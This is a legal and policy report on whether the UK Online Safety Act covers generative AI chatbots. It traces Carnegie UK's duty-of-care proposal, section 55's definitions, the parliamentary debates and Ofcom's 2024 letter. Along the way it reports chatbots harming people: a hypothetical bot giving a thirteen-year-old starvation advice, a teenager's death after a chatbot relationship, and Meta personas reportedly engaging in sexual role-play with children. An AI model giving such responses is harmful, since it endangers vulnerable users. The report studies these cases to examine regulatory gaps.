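# Carnegie UK, Lorna Woods and William Perrin on generative AI and chatbots under the UK Online Safety Act

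## The Online Safety Act, its authors and the services it covers

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the United Kingdom's main law on illegal and harmful material online. It places duties on companies that run certain internet services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces them. Parliament mainly had social networks, forums and search engines in mind, where people come across what others have written or uploaded. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt, came into wide public use only when the Bill was already going through Parliament.

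Suppose a thirteen-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she wants to stop eating, and the chatbot tells her how. No other person sees the conversation. Whether the Act applies to the company that runs the chatbot depends on a few definitions, which do not fit well with the idea that led to the Act.

### Woods, Perrin and the duty of care

That idea came from Lorna Woods, then professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and William Perrin, a trustee of the charity Carnegie UK. In 2018 Carnegie UK published a series of their blogs proposing a new way to regulate social media. Davidson (2023), in *Online safety and Carnegie UK*, traced their thinking to health and safety law. They wanted a statutory duty of care, which would legally require companies to assess and reduce foreseeable harm from how their services are designed and run, with an independent regulator to enforce it. Carnegie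 UK's *Online harms resource page* lists the full proposal, dated April 2019, and a draft Bill from that December.

Woods and Perrin aimed the duty at systems rather than single posts. They compared a social media company to the owner of a public building, who is responsible for the state of the stairs but not for every remark a visitor makes. On a social network, the equivalent of the stairs would be the recommendation system, the ease of forwarding, livestreaming, targeted advertising, or an understaffed complaints desk. The Online Safety Act Network's *Response to the Australian Government's Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act*, which draws on the Carnegie UK work, explains how this would change the handling of takedowns. A regulator would look at the rules, the number and training of moderators, the tolerance for error and the appeals process, so a company could get some decisions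 wrong and still meet its duty.

The same submission gives a reason for preferring one general duty to a set of specific regimes. In 1966 a disaster at Aberfan, a Welsh mining village, killed nearly 150 people. Mine safety law at the time protected mineworkers, and it did not cover the disaster because no mineworker was hurt. The broadly worded Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 came afterwards. A law that names the people or activities it covers will miss the ones its drafters did not think of, so the Network advised the Australian government to describe the functions that create risk rather than types of service "as currently understood".

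Ministers quickly adopted part of the proposal. According to Davidson, the government's 2019 White Paper on online harms had the duty of care at its core, and the University of Essex's *Tracking the work of Professor Lorna Woods OBE and colleagues* attributes the Act itself to the group's work. Both institutions were describing the success of their own people, but the statute partly supports them, since its chapter on user-to-user services is headed "duties of care". Woods and Perrin had proposed one general duty, whereas Parliament enacted several, which apply according to the type of service and the type of content. The Network calls the result a hybrid. It complains that someone has to define the content before anyone can tell which rules apply, which draws attention towards takedown and makes harms that come purely from design, such as addictive features, hard to classify.

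The Act received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. On the same day Carnegie UK announced the end of its online-safety programme, saying that other organisations were better placed to see the law through. Woods and her colleague Maeve Walsh continued their work through the Online Safety Act Network, which coordinates charities and campaign groups as Ofcom puts the Act into practice. Walsh leads the network and Woods is its principal adviser. Woods, by then professor emerita, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that she was still advising it in 2026 (*The Online Safety Act*, uncorrected transcript, 2026).

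### The three kinds of service

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Online Safety Act 2023 Explanatory Notes* (2023) list three kinds of provider that the Act imposes requirements on: those that run user-to-user services, those that run search services, and those that publish their own pornographic content.

Under section 3, a user-to-user service is an internet service on which one user can encounter content that another user generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function that lets users share content this way, even if nobody uses that function. A service made up almost entirely of the company's own material also qualifies if any part of it lets users see each other's contributions.

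A search service is an internet service that is or includes a search engine. Section 229 defines a search engine as something that lets a person search more than one website or database, so a search box that covers only its own site does not count. The Act treats a search engine as "included" in a service only if the same person controls the engine and the service's other parts, which matters to any company that uses another company's search technology. A service with both a search engine and user-to-user functions is normally a user-to-user service. It is a search service only if all the user contributions it enables are of a few minor kinds, such as emails or comments on the provider's own material.

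The third kind of service publishes or displays pornographic content that comes from the provider rather than from users. Content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that it was produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. For services outside the user-to-user and search categories, the provider is whoever controls which content appears. Section 226(15) adds that a person who makes available an automated tool that generates content has control over what the tool generates, so for these services the Act settles who is responsible for a tool's output.

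A service based outside the UK can still be covered. A user-to-user or search service has the necessary link with the UK if it has a significant number of users there or targets the UK as a market. It also has that link if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. Section 4 excludes services that Schedule 1 exempts. The Act has no fourth category for services that generate text or images for the person using them, so a company that offers one comes under these duties only if the service also fits one of the three existing categories.

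### Section 55, phrase by phrase

The Act defines several of its basic terms very broadly. "Content" means anything communicated through an internet service, publicly or privately, including "data of any description". To "encounter" content is to read, view, hear or otherwise experience it. "Harm" is physical or psychological, and includes harm that people do to themselves by acting on content. None of these definitions excludes private conversations or bad advice.

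The Act contains no general definition of "user". Under section 227, a person can be a user without registering, but people acting in the course of the provider's business, including its officers, employees, volunteers and contractors, are excluded. A moderator is therefore not a user while on duty but may be one when off duty.

Section 55(3) uses these terms to define user-generated content. A user must have generated the content "directly on the service", or uploaded or shared it there, and it must be content that "may be encountered by another user, or other users" by means of the service.

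The word "may" means that a post nobody has opened still qualifies. "By means of the service" means that the other user must be able to see the content on that service. If the girl in the example copies the chatbot's reply into a group on a social network, it becomes user-generated content on that network, but its status on the chatbot service does not change. "Another user" is harder to apply. A private message between two people satisfies it because the recipient is another user. When one person is alone with a machine, the answer depends on whether anybody or anything else on the service counts as a user who could see the exchange.

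Under section 55(4)(a), content that a person makes or posts with the help of software, or of an automated tool "applied by the user", still counts as that user's content. Someone who makes a picture with an image generator and posts it to a forum is in the same position as someone who posts a picture they drew by hand. The word "applied" is difficult to interpret because the Act's index of defined terms has no entry for it, or for "artificial intelligence" or "chatbot". The person who applies the tool might be the one who types a prompt, but it might also be the company that built the tool into its service and set it running. Either way, paragraph (a) concerns only the content's origin, and the content must still be open to another user.

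Paragraph (b) allows a bot to be a user in its own right if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is not controlled by the provider of the service or someone acting for the provider. A bot that replies to posts on a social network therefore qualifies if an outsider controls it, but not if the network does. An outsider's bot that only broadcasts the weather appears not to qualify, because it never responds to what people post, though its bulletins may still be user-generated content under paragraph (a) if a user set it going.

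Paragraph (b) is also circular when one person talks to one bot. The person's message is user-generated content only if another user may encounter it, and the bot counts as another user only if it interacts with user-generated content. Neither condition can be met first unless some other user's content is already involved. The drafters seem to have had in mind a bot that joins a group of people, which is the only case where the section reads easily.

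Provider content comes from the company running the service, not from a user. Section 55(7) defines it only to exclude readers' comments and reviews on the provider's own material from regulation. The definition includes content that the provider publishes through an algorithm, including through a tool that the provider makes available on the service. That overlaps with paragraph (a) of section 55(4). For example, if a user posts an image made with a social network's built-in generator, the user has applied a tool that the provider made available. Parliament resolved this overlap by specifying that user-generated content does not count as provider content. Section 236(7) adds that content does not stop being user-generated because the provider's software published or displayed it.

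The duties apply to "regulated" user-generated content, a slightly narrower class that excludes emails, SMS and MMS messages, live voice calls between two users, comments on provider content, and material from recognised news publishers.

*The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, points to a separate rule on illegality, section 59(12), under which content can amount to an offence even though a bot generated it. The firm adds that most serious crimes require intention or knowledge, and that the Act does not expressly settle whether a chatbot can have either, or whether the relevant state of mind is that of its provider or its user.

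The wording has hardly changed since 2023. The revised text of August 2024 has section 55 as Parliament enacted it, and in July 2026 the official register of amendments, *Changes to Legislation Results*, listed none to section 3. Two Acts changed the regime in 2026, but Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026), which summarises the changes, mentions no amendment to section 55. One of the two, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, gave ministers a power to rewrite almost any of the Online Safety Act's definitions by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content.

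### What a service in scope must do

Section 7 requires every regulated user-to-user service to assess the risk of illegal content and then to act on it under section 10. Illegal content is content that amounts to an offence the Act counts as relevant. These services also have duties on reporting tools, complaints, freedom of expression, privacy and record-keeping. Search services have parallel duties. In 2026 Parliament added a requirement, which Winston Taylor describes, to take down within 48 hours of a report any intimate images shared without consent.

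Providers must also assess whether children are likely to access the service. If so, they must carry out a separate children's risk assessment and protect children from content that is lawful for adults but harmful to children. These duties came fully into force on 25 July 2025, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026).

The Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornography on two kinds of service. Section 12 covers user-to-user services that allow pornography and are likely to be accessed by children. Section 81, in force since 17 January 2025, covers services that publish their own pornography. Under both sections the check must be highly effective, and asking users to tick a box declaring that they are over 18 does not count as age verification.

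Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue for a breach, whichever is higher, so the 10% limit applies to companies with revenue above £180 million. Bristows' *The Online Safety Act* adds that a service can face an order to cease in the most serious cases. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, expects the Act to be fully in operation only by mid-2027.

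Some of the fines so far are well below the maximum. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running log of enforcement, records a £700,000 penalty in September 2026 against the pornography site Xgroovy under section 12, with £30,000 more for failing to answer an information request on time. First Time Videos, which published its own pornography without adequate age checks, paid the £80,000 it was liable for and blocked its UK users.

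## What Carnegie UK's analysts found while the Bill was in Parliament, 2022–2023

In early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT was released, peers were asking ministers about another new technology, the metaverse. The term is a loose name for online worlds where people meet through on-screen figures called avatars. In *Regulating the future*, Woods and Perrin (2022) tested the draft Bill against such worlds and concluded that the regime would "roughly work, with some tweaks".

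They based this on the Bill's broad definitions. When a user moves an avatar across a virtual square in view of another user, the avatar is producing content under the Bill. One hypothetical onlooker is enough, and Woods and Perrin found no minimum amount of content needed for the rules to apply. A company that lets people meet in a virtual world would therefore have duties towards them.

The definition's weak point was the word "user", which excluded the provider. Anything the provider itself put into the virtual world would fall outside the definition unless a user shared it. Woods and Perrin noted in a single sentence that this might leave out "dangerous features programmed into the environment". Elsewhere in the article, they describe a popular virtual-reality game in which players had to hold a virtual gun to their own heads and fire to progress. They used it to show how intense harm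 in virtual reality can be, but it is also an example of this gap, because the provider wrote the scene and no other player needs to be present for it to do harm.

This is an awkward result for a law that grew out of the duty of care. In Woods and Perrin's comparison with a public building, the owner was responsible for the safety of the stairs. A company that runs a virtual world also builds the stairs, but the draft Bill might not have covered a dangerous staircase unless it affected what users did to one another.

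They also saw that it would be hard to distinguish the company's content from the user's. An object that someone makes with a creative tool is presumably that person's content, especially if a third party supplied the tool. But someone who walks around in a ready-made avatar, exactly as the company programmed it, might not be generating any content.

### Three questions about machine-made content

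Woods returned to the subject in June 2023 with Alexandros Antoniou, a lecturer in media law at Essex. Ministers had by then told Parliament more than once that the metaverse was "in scope". Woods and Antoniou (2023) split that phrase into three questions in *The Metaverse and Machine Generated Content*: whether the regime regulates the service, whether it covers the content or behaviour, and whether it obliges the provider to do something. A company has to act only if the answer to all three is yes.

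A metaverse service easily passes the first test, because some regulated user content is enough to bring it into scope, even if much of what people see there comes from the company. A minister can therefore truthfully call a service "in scope" without settling anything about a particular item on it.

Many of the Bill's duties referred simply to "content", while clause 49, which became section 55 of the Act, defined a narrower class of regulated user-generated content. Woods and Antoniou assumed that this was a drafting glitch, since clause 49 would otherwise have had no purpose. On that assumption, they argued, content counts if a user was the "motivating force" behind it, even if the user worked through a bot or other automated tool. Content that the service generates without the user is outside the regime.

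The Bill's test for content that nobody uploads or shares was whether a user had generated it "directly" on the service, and Woods and Antoniou found it unclear exactly what that word covered. A user who steers an avatar probably generates its actions. Scenery and buildings are probably not user-generated, because they would be there whether or not anyone logged in. An intermediate case is a player whose action in a game sets off a response that the company wrote in advance. Woods and Antoniou left open whether the player has generated that response, and whether it matters if the player could only choose from a short menu.

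The content must also be capable of reaching another user, so a game whose players never interact would be outside the regime. The analysts applied the same reasoning to an example Baroness Harding had given in the House of Lords, of abusers who order virtual-reality scenes featuring avatars of children. If no other user could encounter such a scene, the regime might not apply, whether or not the scene was criminal.

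On the third question, providers only have to act on content that is illegal or, where children are likely to use the service, harmful to children. The first category is narrow. Except for a list of priority offences, using, possessing, viewing, publishing or disseminating the content must itself be a crime, so a video of an assault is not illegal content merely because the assault was a crime. An attack by one avatar on another may not be an offence, because an avatar is not a person.

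Woods and Antoniou illustrated the gap around provider content with a hypothetical virtual school playground aimed at children. The provider places a strip joint with an explicit window display behind the playground. No user made the strip joint, and it might not break the criminal law, so they found it unclear how anyone would hold the provider responsible.

Prosecutors can charge a company directly when its own output is criminal. Woods and Antoniou expected the "mental elements" of intention and knowledge to cause difficulty in such cases. A company that builds a generator, unlike one that writes a threatening message itself, may not know what the output will be. In their recommendations, they asked how far the Bill covered provider content, machine-made or otherwise, beyond its separate rules for pornography.

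### The three questions and a private conversation

Woods and Antoniou were writing about virtual worlds and did not apply their test to a chatbot. The application below is this report's own.

If the thirteen-year-old who asks how to stop eating is using a standalone chatbot, which doesn't let one user see what another has written, the Bill would not cover the service. It could cover the chatbot if it searched widely enough to count as a search service, was part of a social network, or had its own way for users to share content.

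Suppose the service is a social network with a built-in chatbot. The girl generated her own message, but it is less clear who generated the reply. It would not exist without her prompt, so she seems to be the motivating force. Yet she did not choose its words, and the company trained and runs the system that produced them. The reply resembles the middle case of the preset response, except that nobody wrote it in advance, so both she and the company chose it less deliberately. Even if a court decided that she had generated it, another user would still have to be able to encounter it, and nobody else can see her conversation. The network's own chatbot does not count as another user, because the provider controls it.

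The third question would be easy to answer. The Act requires services to prevent children from encountering instructions for an eating disorder. The reply is therefore the kind of content Parliament wanted to keep from her, but it falls outside that duty because of who produced it and who else could have read it.

### Amendment 125 and the minister's assurances

Peers had tried to deal with machine-made content a few weeks before Woods and Antoniou wrote. UK Parliament's amendment paper lists Baroness Kidron, Lord Sarfraz and Baroness Finlay of Llandaff as the sponsors of Amendment 125, and Baroness Harding of Winscombe moved it on 25 May 2023 in Kidron's absence. It would have treated machine-generated content as user-generated content in any of four situations:

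- making or using it involved interacting with user-generated content;
- it took the form or identity of a user;
- it was illegal or belonged to the Bill's categories of content harmful to children, or would have done so in another format;
- a user had helped to generate any part of it by a command, prompt or other instruction, "however minimal".

Harding based her case on what a specialist police unit had shown members of both Houses. According to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Committee (9th Day)*, she said that offenders could upload a photograph of a neighbour's child and obtain realistic abuse images, or order tailor-made virtual-reality scenes from commercial suppliers. She said officers could not keep up with the volume or easily tell generated children from real ones who needed rescue. She called the amendment "very modest" and asked the minister to explain, if he thought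 the Bill already covered each part of it, how it did so, in enough detail for a future court. She also asked whether an automated process that made such material at scale, with no user-to-user function, would fall outside the Bill's scope.

Baroness Fox of Buckley opposed the amendment. She argued that if the law treated AI output as user content, only large technology companies would have the lawyers and engineers to handle the liability, and British users might lose access to new products. She cited Google's chatbot Bard, which was then unavailable in the European Union because of data protection rules.

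The fourth situation was the broadest. A chatbot's reply normally follows a prompt, so almost every reply on a service already within the regime would have become user-generated content, including one that only a single child could see. A standalone chatbot would probably still have fallen outside the regime, because the amendment changed clause 49 but not the separate definition of a user-to-user service, which such a chatbot would not have met. Harding's question about automated processes with no user-to-user function was therefore a good one, and the minister did not answer it directly.

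That minister, Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, replied that the Bill already met the amendment's intent. He said machine-generated content on a user-to-user service would be in scope unless the provider controlled the bot or tool that produced it. His examples were malicious bots that abuse people on social media, and ChatGPT output that a user shares on a regulated service. Search services with AI-powered features would have to meet the search duties. A provider's own customer service chatbot would be out of scope because it was "low risk", which would make regulation disproportionate.

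His answer was sound for bots operating among users and for text that someone copies from ChatGPT and posts elsewhere. The fourth part of the amendment could also have covered private replies from a provider's own chatbot, but for those he offered only the customer service example. He justified the exclusion on the grounds of low risk, but it depended on control. A company has as much control over a general-purpose chatbot that talks to children about suicide as a shop has over one that tracks parcels.

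Harding noticed this and told the minister that she did not understand the technical difference between a customer service bot and other bots. She worried that there might be more kinds the Bill would miss. But she was encouraged by what he had put on the record and withdrew the amendment. The Committee agreed clause 49 without it.

Parkinson had given an earlier assurance in February, in reply to a written question about whether ChatGPT and Bard were within the Bill and, if not, what else would hold their makers responsible. Parkinson (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that content from AI bots was in scope "where it interacts with user-generated content, such as on Twitter". That condition excludes a person using ChatGPT alone on its own website, but he did not say so, nor did he say what else would hold the makers responsible. The exclusion was easy to miss. Information Age's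 *AI chatbots to be subject to UK Online Safety Bill* quoted the condition in full but still reported that content from ChatGPT and Bard would fall within the Bill.

In the May debate, peers also discussed the mental element, though mainly for bots that other people bring onto a platform. Lord Allan of Hallam observed that the law normally looks for a "controlling mind", and asked who could be held liable if an AI system produced something illegal that its user had not expected and its developer had never contemplated. Under the Bill, a platform judging whether a bot's content was illegal would consider the conduct and intent of the person it could assume controlled the bot. Lord Knight of Weymouth wanted to add the bot's owner, in case nobody could identify the controller. Parkinson thought that platforms could usually infer intent from the circumstances and the bot's normal behaviour. When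 Knight asked about a bot that was out of control, Parkinson said the answer depended on what that meant, and offered to work through examples later.

Carnegie UK had worked on three amendments before the House that offered a remedy without settling what a bot was. They would have required Ofcom to assess and report on future risks, and the Secretary of State to consider harms from services as a whole, not only from regulated content. The Bishop of Chelmsford thanked the charity for its work, and Woods and Antoniou also urged ministers to accept the amendments. Parkinson had already rejected them in May because he said they duplicated Ofcom's existing duties and powers. He pointed to the review the Secretary of State must carry out between two and five years after the provisions take effect, which would consider new technologies such as AI.

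The government brought forward its own changes at the next stage, on 6 July, extending references to a "bot" to cover a "bot or other automated tool". Parkinson told peers that the amendments "put out of doubt important provisions relating to generative AI" (Church in Parliament, *Online Safety Bill*, 2023). They made it harder for someone to hide behind an automated account. In the same debate (also in Parallel Parliament, 2023), Lord Clement-Jones welcomed them but pointed out that they dealt with people who use or set off a bot. He had tabled Amendment 152A about cases where the provider generates content automatically and a person interacts with it "as if that environment were another user". He thought the government had considered this for pornography but might have left a problem in Part 3, which sets duties on user-to-user and search services. The enacted section 55 still excludes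 bots that the provider controls.

### A health-and-safety model for AI

Carnegie UK made two submissions on AI regulation in its own name in 2023. In the first, a June response to the government's AI White Paper, Carnegie UK (2023) listed the Online Safety Bill among the laws that would address current harms from technology. It said the government had confirmed that the Bill "covers AI", and cited the Lords proceedings of 25 May as one of two references. That same month, Woods and Antoniou asked on the charity's website whether the Bill adequately covered provider content. The two positions are consistent only if "covers AI" means that the Bill covers some uses of AI. Carnegie UK (2023) repeated the assurance in September, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots.

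Both submissions discuss how to regulate AI in general, and neither examines how the Bill would apply to a chatbot. Their main proposal comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which had also inspired the duty of care. Section 6 of the Act requires anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work to ensure that it is safe and to carry out the necessary testing. In 2018 Carnegie UK worked with Lord Stevenson of Balmacara on a parliamentary question about whether the Act applied to AI. Ministers replied that section 6 does apply to artificial intelligence and machine learning software, and that suppliers are responsible for developing tests sufficient to show that the product is safe. Carnegie UK complained in June 2023 that this had "languished in obscurity" while people speculated about new AI laws.

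The argument is partly economic. If a company can release a harmful product without paying for the harm, workers, customers and third parties bear the cost. A duty to test returns that cost to the company that created the risk. In its September evidence, Carnegie UK wanted developers and the businesses that build on their models each to answer for their own choices. It cited the 2020 Bridges case, in which the courts held that South Wales Police should have checked for bias in the facial recognition technology it used. A company that puts another firm's model into a chatbot for teenagers would similarly be responsible for choosing that model, while the developer would remain responsible for how it was made.

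Section 6 itself would not help the girl in the example, because it covers articles for use at work. Carnegie UK mentioned that consumer protection law might be relevant to consumer-facing chatbots but did not develop the point. But a supplier's duty modelled on section 6 would avoid the recurring difficulty in the Online Safety Bill, because nobody would need to decide whether the girl or the company had generated the reply, or whether another user could have seen it. The regulator would ask whether the company had tested its chatbot properly before offering it to children.

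Carnegie UK combined this with a version of the precautionary principle that government risk specialists had developed in 2002, after the public controversies over BSE (mad cow disease) and genetically modified food. The principle applies when there is good reason to believe that harm may occur but the risk is too uncertain to assess with confidence. Under this version, a potentially harmful activity may proceed "at risk", with regulators supervising it while the evidence comes in, although many people take precaution to mean prohibition. Carnegie UK called the mood around AI in 2023 a "moral panic", but it objected to the government's "wait and see" approach. It argued that AI was spreading so fast that harmful features would be entrenched before regulators had gathered enough evidence to act.

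In its White Paper, the government left AI to the existing regulators, each in its own sector, so that it could gather evidence and adapt the rules. It thought specific action on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, "would be premature" because it might stifle innovation. Ministers also thought that a new regulator for all of AI would cause confusion and conflict with the work of existing ones. Carnegie UK agreed about the new regulator, but doubted that the existing ones had the money, staff or legal powers to share what they learned. It noted that Ofcom had needed authority to recruit 300 people for online safety alone, on top of a staff of about 1,000.

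Carnegie UK's version of precaution answers part of the government's case, since it would not require the science to be settled before a product was released. It is less convincing on how a supplier would prove a general-purpose chatbot safe. The maker of a factory machine knows roughly what the machine will do and who will stand near it, whereas people can ask a chatbot almost anything. The 2018 answer left the design of the tests to the supplier, and neither of Carnegie UK's submissions explained what an adequate chatbot test would involve.

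## Ofcom's open letter and the dispute over its reading, 2024–2025

Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), dated 8 November, explained how the regulator thought the Act applied to chatbots. It came a year after the Act became law and a month before its first duties took effect, and it followed two incidents. In one, a teenager in the United States had died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. Wiggin's *Generative AI and chatbots*, a law firm's note on the letter, adds that he was 14 and took his own life.

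Ofcom had learned of the other incident only the week before. Users of a chatbot platform had made "virtual clones" of real people, including two dead British children, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Molly died at 14 in 2017 after viewing online material about suicide and self-harm. Brianna was 16 when two other teenagers murdered her in 2023.

### The situations in the letter

Ofcom considers a site or app a user-to-user service if it includes a chatbot and lets users share the chatbot's output with other users. One example is a group chat in which several people talk to the same chatbot. This applies whether the chatbot is the whole product or one feature of a social network.

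Ofcom confirmed that AI-generated material a user shares on such a service is user-generated content, wherever the user made it, and gave deepfake fraud as an example. This part of the letter was uncontroversial. The internet lawyer Graham Smith had already written in *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* that section 55 put the point "beyond any doubt".

Ofcom's position on user-made chatbots was bolder. It said that a service that lets people create chatbots and offer them to other users is a user-to-user service, and that anything those chatbots produce is user-generated content. The letter's only support for this is a footnote summarising the statutory definition, but the Act can be read to support it. The person who creates a character can be said to apply an automated tool, and someone else who talks to the character is "another user" who encounters what the tool produces. On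 that reading, even a private conversation with the character involves two users, although its creator is absent.

The difficulty with Ofcom's reading is that the creator may have written only a few lines of description, while the company's model produces every word of the replies. Taylor Wessing partly supports Ofcom, arguing that the test is who applies the tool, not who controls it. On that test, a user who "hires" a chatbot from another company could still be responsible for generating its content.

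Ofcom also counted generative AI tools as search services if they let people search more than one website or database. These included tools that alter or add to the results of an existing search engine and standalone chatbots that give live results from the internet. Ofcom's example was a chatbot that answers a health question with results from medical advice sites and patient forums.

The last situation was a site or app with a tool that can generate pornographic material. Such a service must use highly effective age checks to keep children out. A footnote limits this duty to pornography in image, video or audio form, so it would not apply to a chatbot that engages in sexual role-play only in text.

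### The duties and the letter's legal force

Ofcom reminded user-to-user and search services of their duties on risk assessment, risk reduction and reporting tools. They had until mid-March 2025 to complete their first assessments of illegal harms. Ofcom also listed measures from its draft codes of practice that it thought would help with generative AI:

- a named person accountable for compliance;
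- a trained and adequately resourced moderation team that can take illegal posts down quickly;
- highly effective age checks where a service allows the content most harmful to children;
- reporting and complaints systems that are easy to use.

Taylor Wessing considers such measures "almost certainly insufficient" for chatbots. A moderator can remove a post before most of its potential readers see it, but a chatbot's reply reaches its only reader immediately. The firm suggests looking at the safeguards services use for livestreams, which present a similar problem. It also warns that small print about a chatbot's accuracy would not satisfy the duties.

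The letter has no legal force of its own. Smith explains that a company that follows one of Ofcom's codes of practice is treated as having met the Act's safety duties, but following an open letter gives no such protection. The letter cannot add to the Act, and a court could disagree with it. It does serve as a warning of how Ofcom is likely to use its enforcement powers, and Ofcom stressed that the Act's duties were mandatory and that it was prepared to issue fines.

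Lawyers read the letter differently. Wiggin thought it left "no room for doubt" that generative AI systems and chatbot tools were within the Act. Pinsent Masons' *Online Safety Act duties cover gen-AI and chatbots, Ofcom confirms* quoted one of the firm's lawyers, who called the letter a "valuable reminder" that the Act treats AI-generated content like human content. Inside Privacy's *Ofcom explains how the UK Online Safety Act will apply* said more cautiously that generative AI tools "may fall" within scope. That is closer to what Ofcom wrote, since every situation in the letter depends on a particular feature of the service, not merely on its being a chatbot.

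### The same answer from five services

More than a year later, Ofcom described which chatbots the Act does not cover. According to its explainer *AI chatbots and online regulation* (18 December 2025), a chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

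Suppose the thirteen-year-old who wants to stop eating puts her question to five services, and each gives her the same harmful answer. Children are likely to use all five, and each has only the features described.

| Service | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with no web search and no sharing | The Act does not apply | The service meets all three of Ofcom's conditions |
| A chatbot that searches live websites | The search duties probably cover the answer | The chatbot found the answer by searching several sites |
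| A chatbot in a group chat | The user-to-user duties probably cover the answer | Other people in the group can read it |
| A library of user-made characters | The user-to-user duties cover the answer, on Ofcom's reading | Another user created the character she is talking to |
| A pornographic image generator with a chat window | Only the age-check duty applies | The service can generate pornography, but has no search or sharing |

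The chatbot's answer in the group chat is probably user-generated content, but this is not certain. The company controls the chatbot, so the chatbot cannot itself be a user. Its answer is user-generated content only if the girl, or whoever else in the group asked the question, generated it by using the chatbot as a tool. Ofcom's letter implies this but does not state it directly.

On the pornographic service, a working age check would stop the girl before she could ask anything. But the law would protect her only because the service carries pornography. The company would have no duty to stop the chatbot giving advice on starvation, and an eighteen-year-old who passed the check would receive the same answer.

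These results depend little on how dangerous the answer is. The Act does not protect the girl when she is alone with a chatbot that relies only on its training, whereas in a group chat someone might notice and tell her to get help. The Online Safety Act Network was trying to avoid gaps like this when it advised Australia to regulate risky functions rather than types of service.

### A company's own chatbot on a social network

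The table leaves out a common arrangement, in which a social network offers users its own chatbot. Ofcom's explainer says a chatbot "is covered by the rules" if it is part of a regulated service, but lawyers have questioned whether this requires the network to do anything about what the chatbot tells people.

Taylor Wessing's doubt comes from the Act's definitions. A user-to-user service must act on illegal content and content harmful to children, but sections 59(14) and 60(6) limit the relevant risks to those from regulated user-generated content. An account controlled by the provider does not produce user-generated content, whether software or an employee runs it. The network might therefore have to consider its chatbot in a risk assessment and still find no content it had a duty to act on.

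The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found a similar problem in its inquiry into misinformation. Its July 2025 report asked Ofcom and the government to confirm that services must act on every risk they identify, whether or not Ofcom's codes mention it. Without this requirement, a company can record a risk and take no further action.

Rei-Anderson, writing in February 2026 for CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, accepted that many chatbots fall within the Act's scope because they are part of a social network or other regulated service. But he argued that the duties do not cover material the chatbot itself generates. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act*, a slightly updated version of Taylor Wessing's analysis, still treated the question as open in May 2026.

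On the other side, a user who calls up the network's chatbot in a public thread has arguably applied a tool, and other people can read the reply. Smith also notes that services must manage the risk of harm from illegal use of the service, as well as from illegal content, and that this can require changes to functionalities and algorithms. A network whose chatbot helped someone plan a fraud might therefore have to act even if the chatbot's words were not user-generated content. Neither argument applies to the girl, because nobody else can read her conversation and asking for dieting advice is not an offence.

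Illegal content also raises the problem of intent. Taylor Wessing thinks it may be easier to infer intent behind a chatbot that follows fixed rules than behind a less predictable AI system. If so, a company could find it harder to classify an output as illegal because it had less control over what its product says. The test for content harmful to children avoids this problem because it depends on the effect on the child, not the author's state of mind.

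In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots and virtual personas would take part in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is ‘muddled and confused’, charity warns* records that Meta called the testing behind the report manipulative and unrepresentative but changed its products. If Taylor Wessing is right, the duties would differ between a persona run by Meta and one made by another user, even if both sent a child the same messages.

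### Whether web search should matter

Under Ofcom's explainer, whether the Act covers a standalone chatbot can depend on whether the chatbot has web search. There is some logic to this, because Parliament regulated search engines for leading people to material on other sites, and a chatbot that retrieves pages from those sites does much the same. In Smith's view, if a regulated search engine uses AI, the AI-driven parts are in scope "along with the rest".

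The search duties may also avoid the problem with provider content. Taylor Wessing points out that the Act defines search results as content presented "by operation of the search engine" in response to a request. The results do not have to reproduce what someone else wrote, and the restriction to user-generated content in section 59(14) does not apply to search. A chatbot's summary of several web pages could therefore count as a search result, although Rei-Anderson does not think the duties extend to what a search-enabled chatbot generates.

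But under the same definition, the girl's protection could change from one message to the next without her knowing, because many chatbots search the web for some questions and answer others from their training alone. If her question prompts a search, the reply may be search content, but otherwise it is hard to see how a search engine presented the reply to her. An answer given without a search might also be worse, because it would not draw on a health service's website.

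Taylor Wessing also asks whether a chatbot provider that uses another company's search engine has enough control over the engine to be running a search service, or is merely a customer of the search company. It calls the definition of a search engine "somewhat circular", since it amounts to something that lets people search. The firm thinks ChatGPT's search function could well qualify, but can't say where search ends and the chatbot begins.

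In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked the government about conversations in which a person talks to a chatbot and no search takes place. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that the Act regulates chatbots that let users share content with one another and those that search live websites (Parallel Parliament, *Internet*, 2025). She added that over 100,000 services were in scope, many of them with chatbots. That figure does not show how many chatbot conversations the duties cover.

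### What Ofcom and ministers told MPs

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up in Molly Russell's memory, criticised Ofcom in April 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, called the regulator's response to the risks of chatbots "muddled and confused". He said Ofcom had "repeatedly declined" to say whether chatbots could trigger the Act's illegal content duties. He wanted Ofcom to answer the question and, if the Act had loopholes, explain how to close them.

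On 29 April 2025, Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy delivery, told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act treats harmful AI-generated content like any other content (*Oral evidence*, 2025). But he said the legal position on some technology was "not entirely clear or it is complex". He thought the Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances but not all, and said that merely chatting with a chatbot was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". He offered to work with the government and Parliament to build on the legislation.

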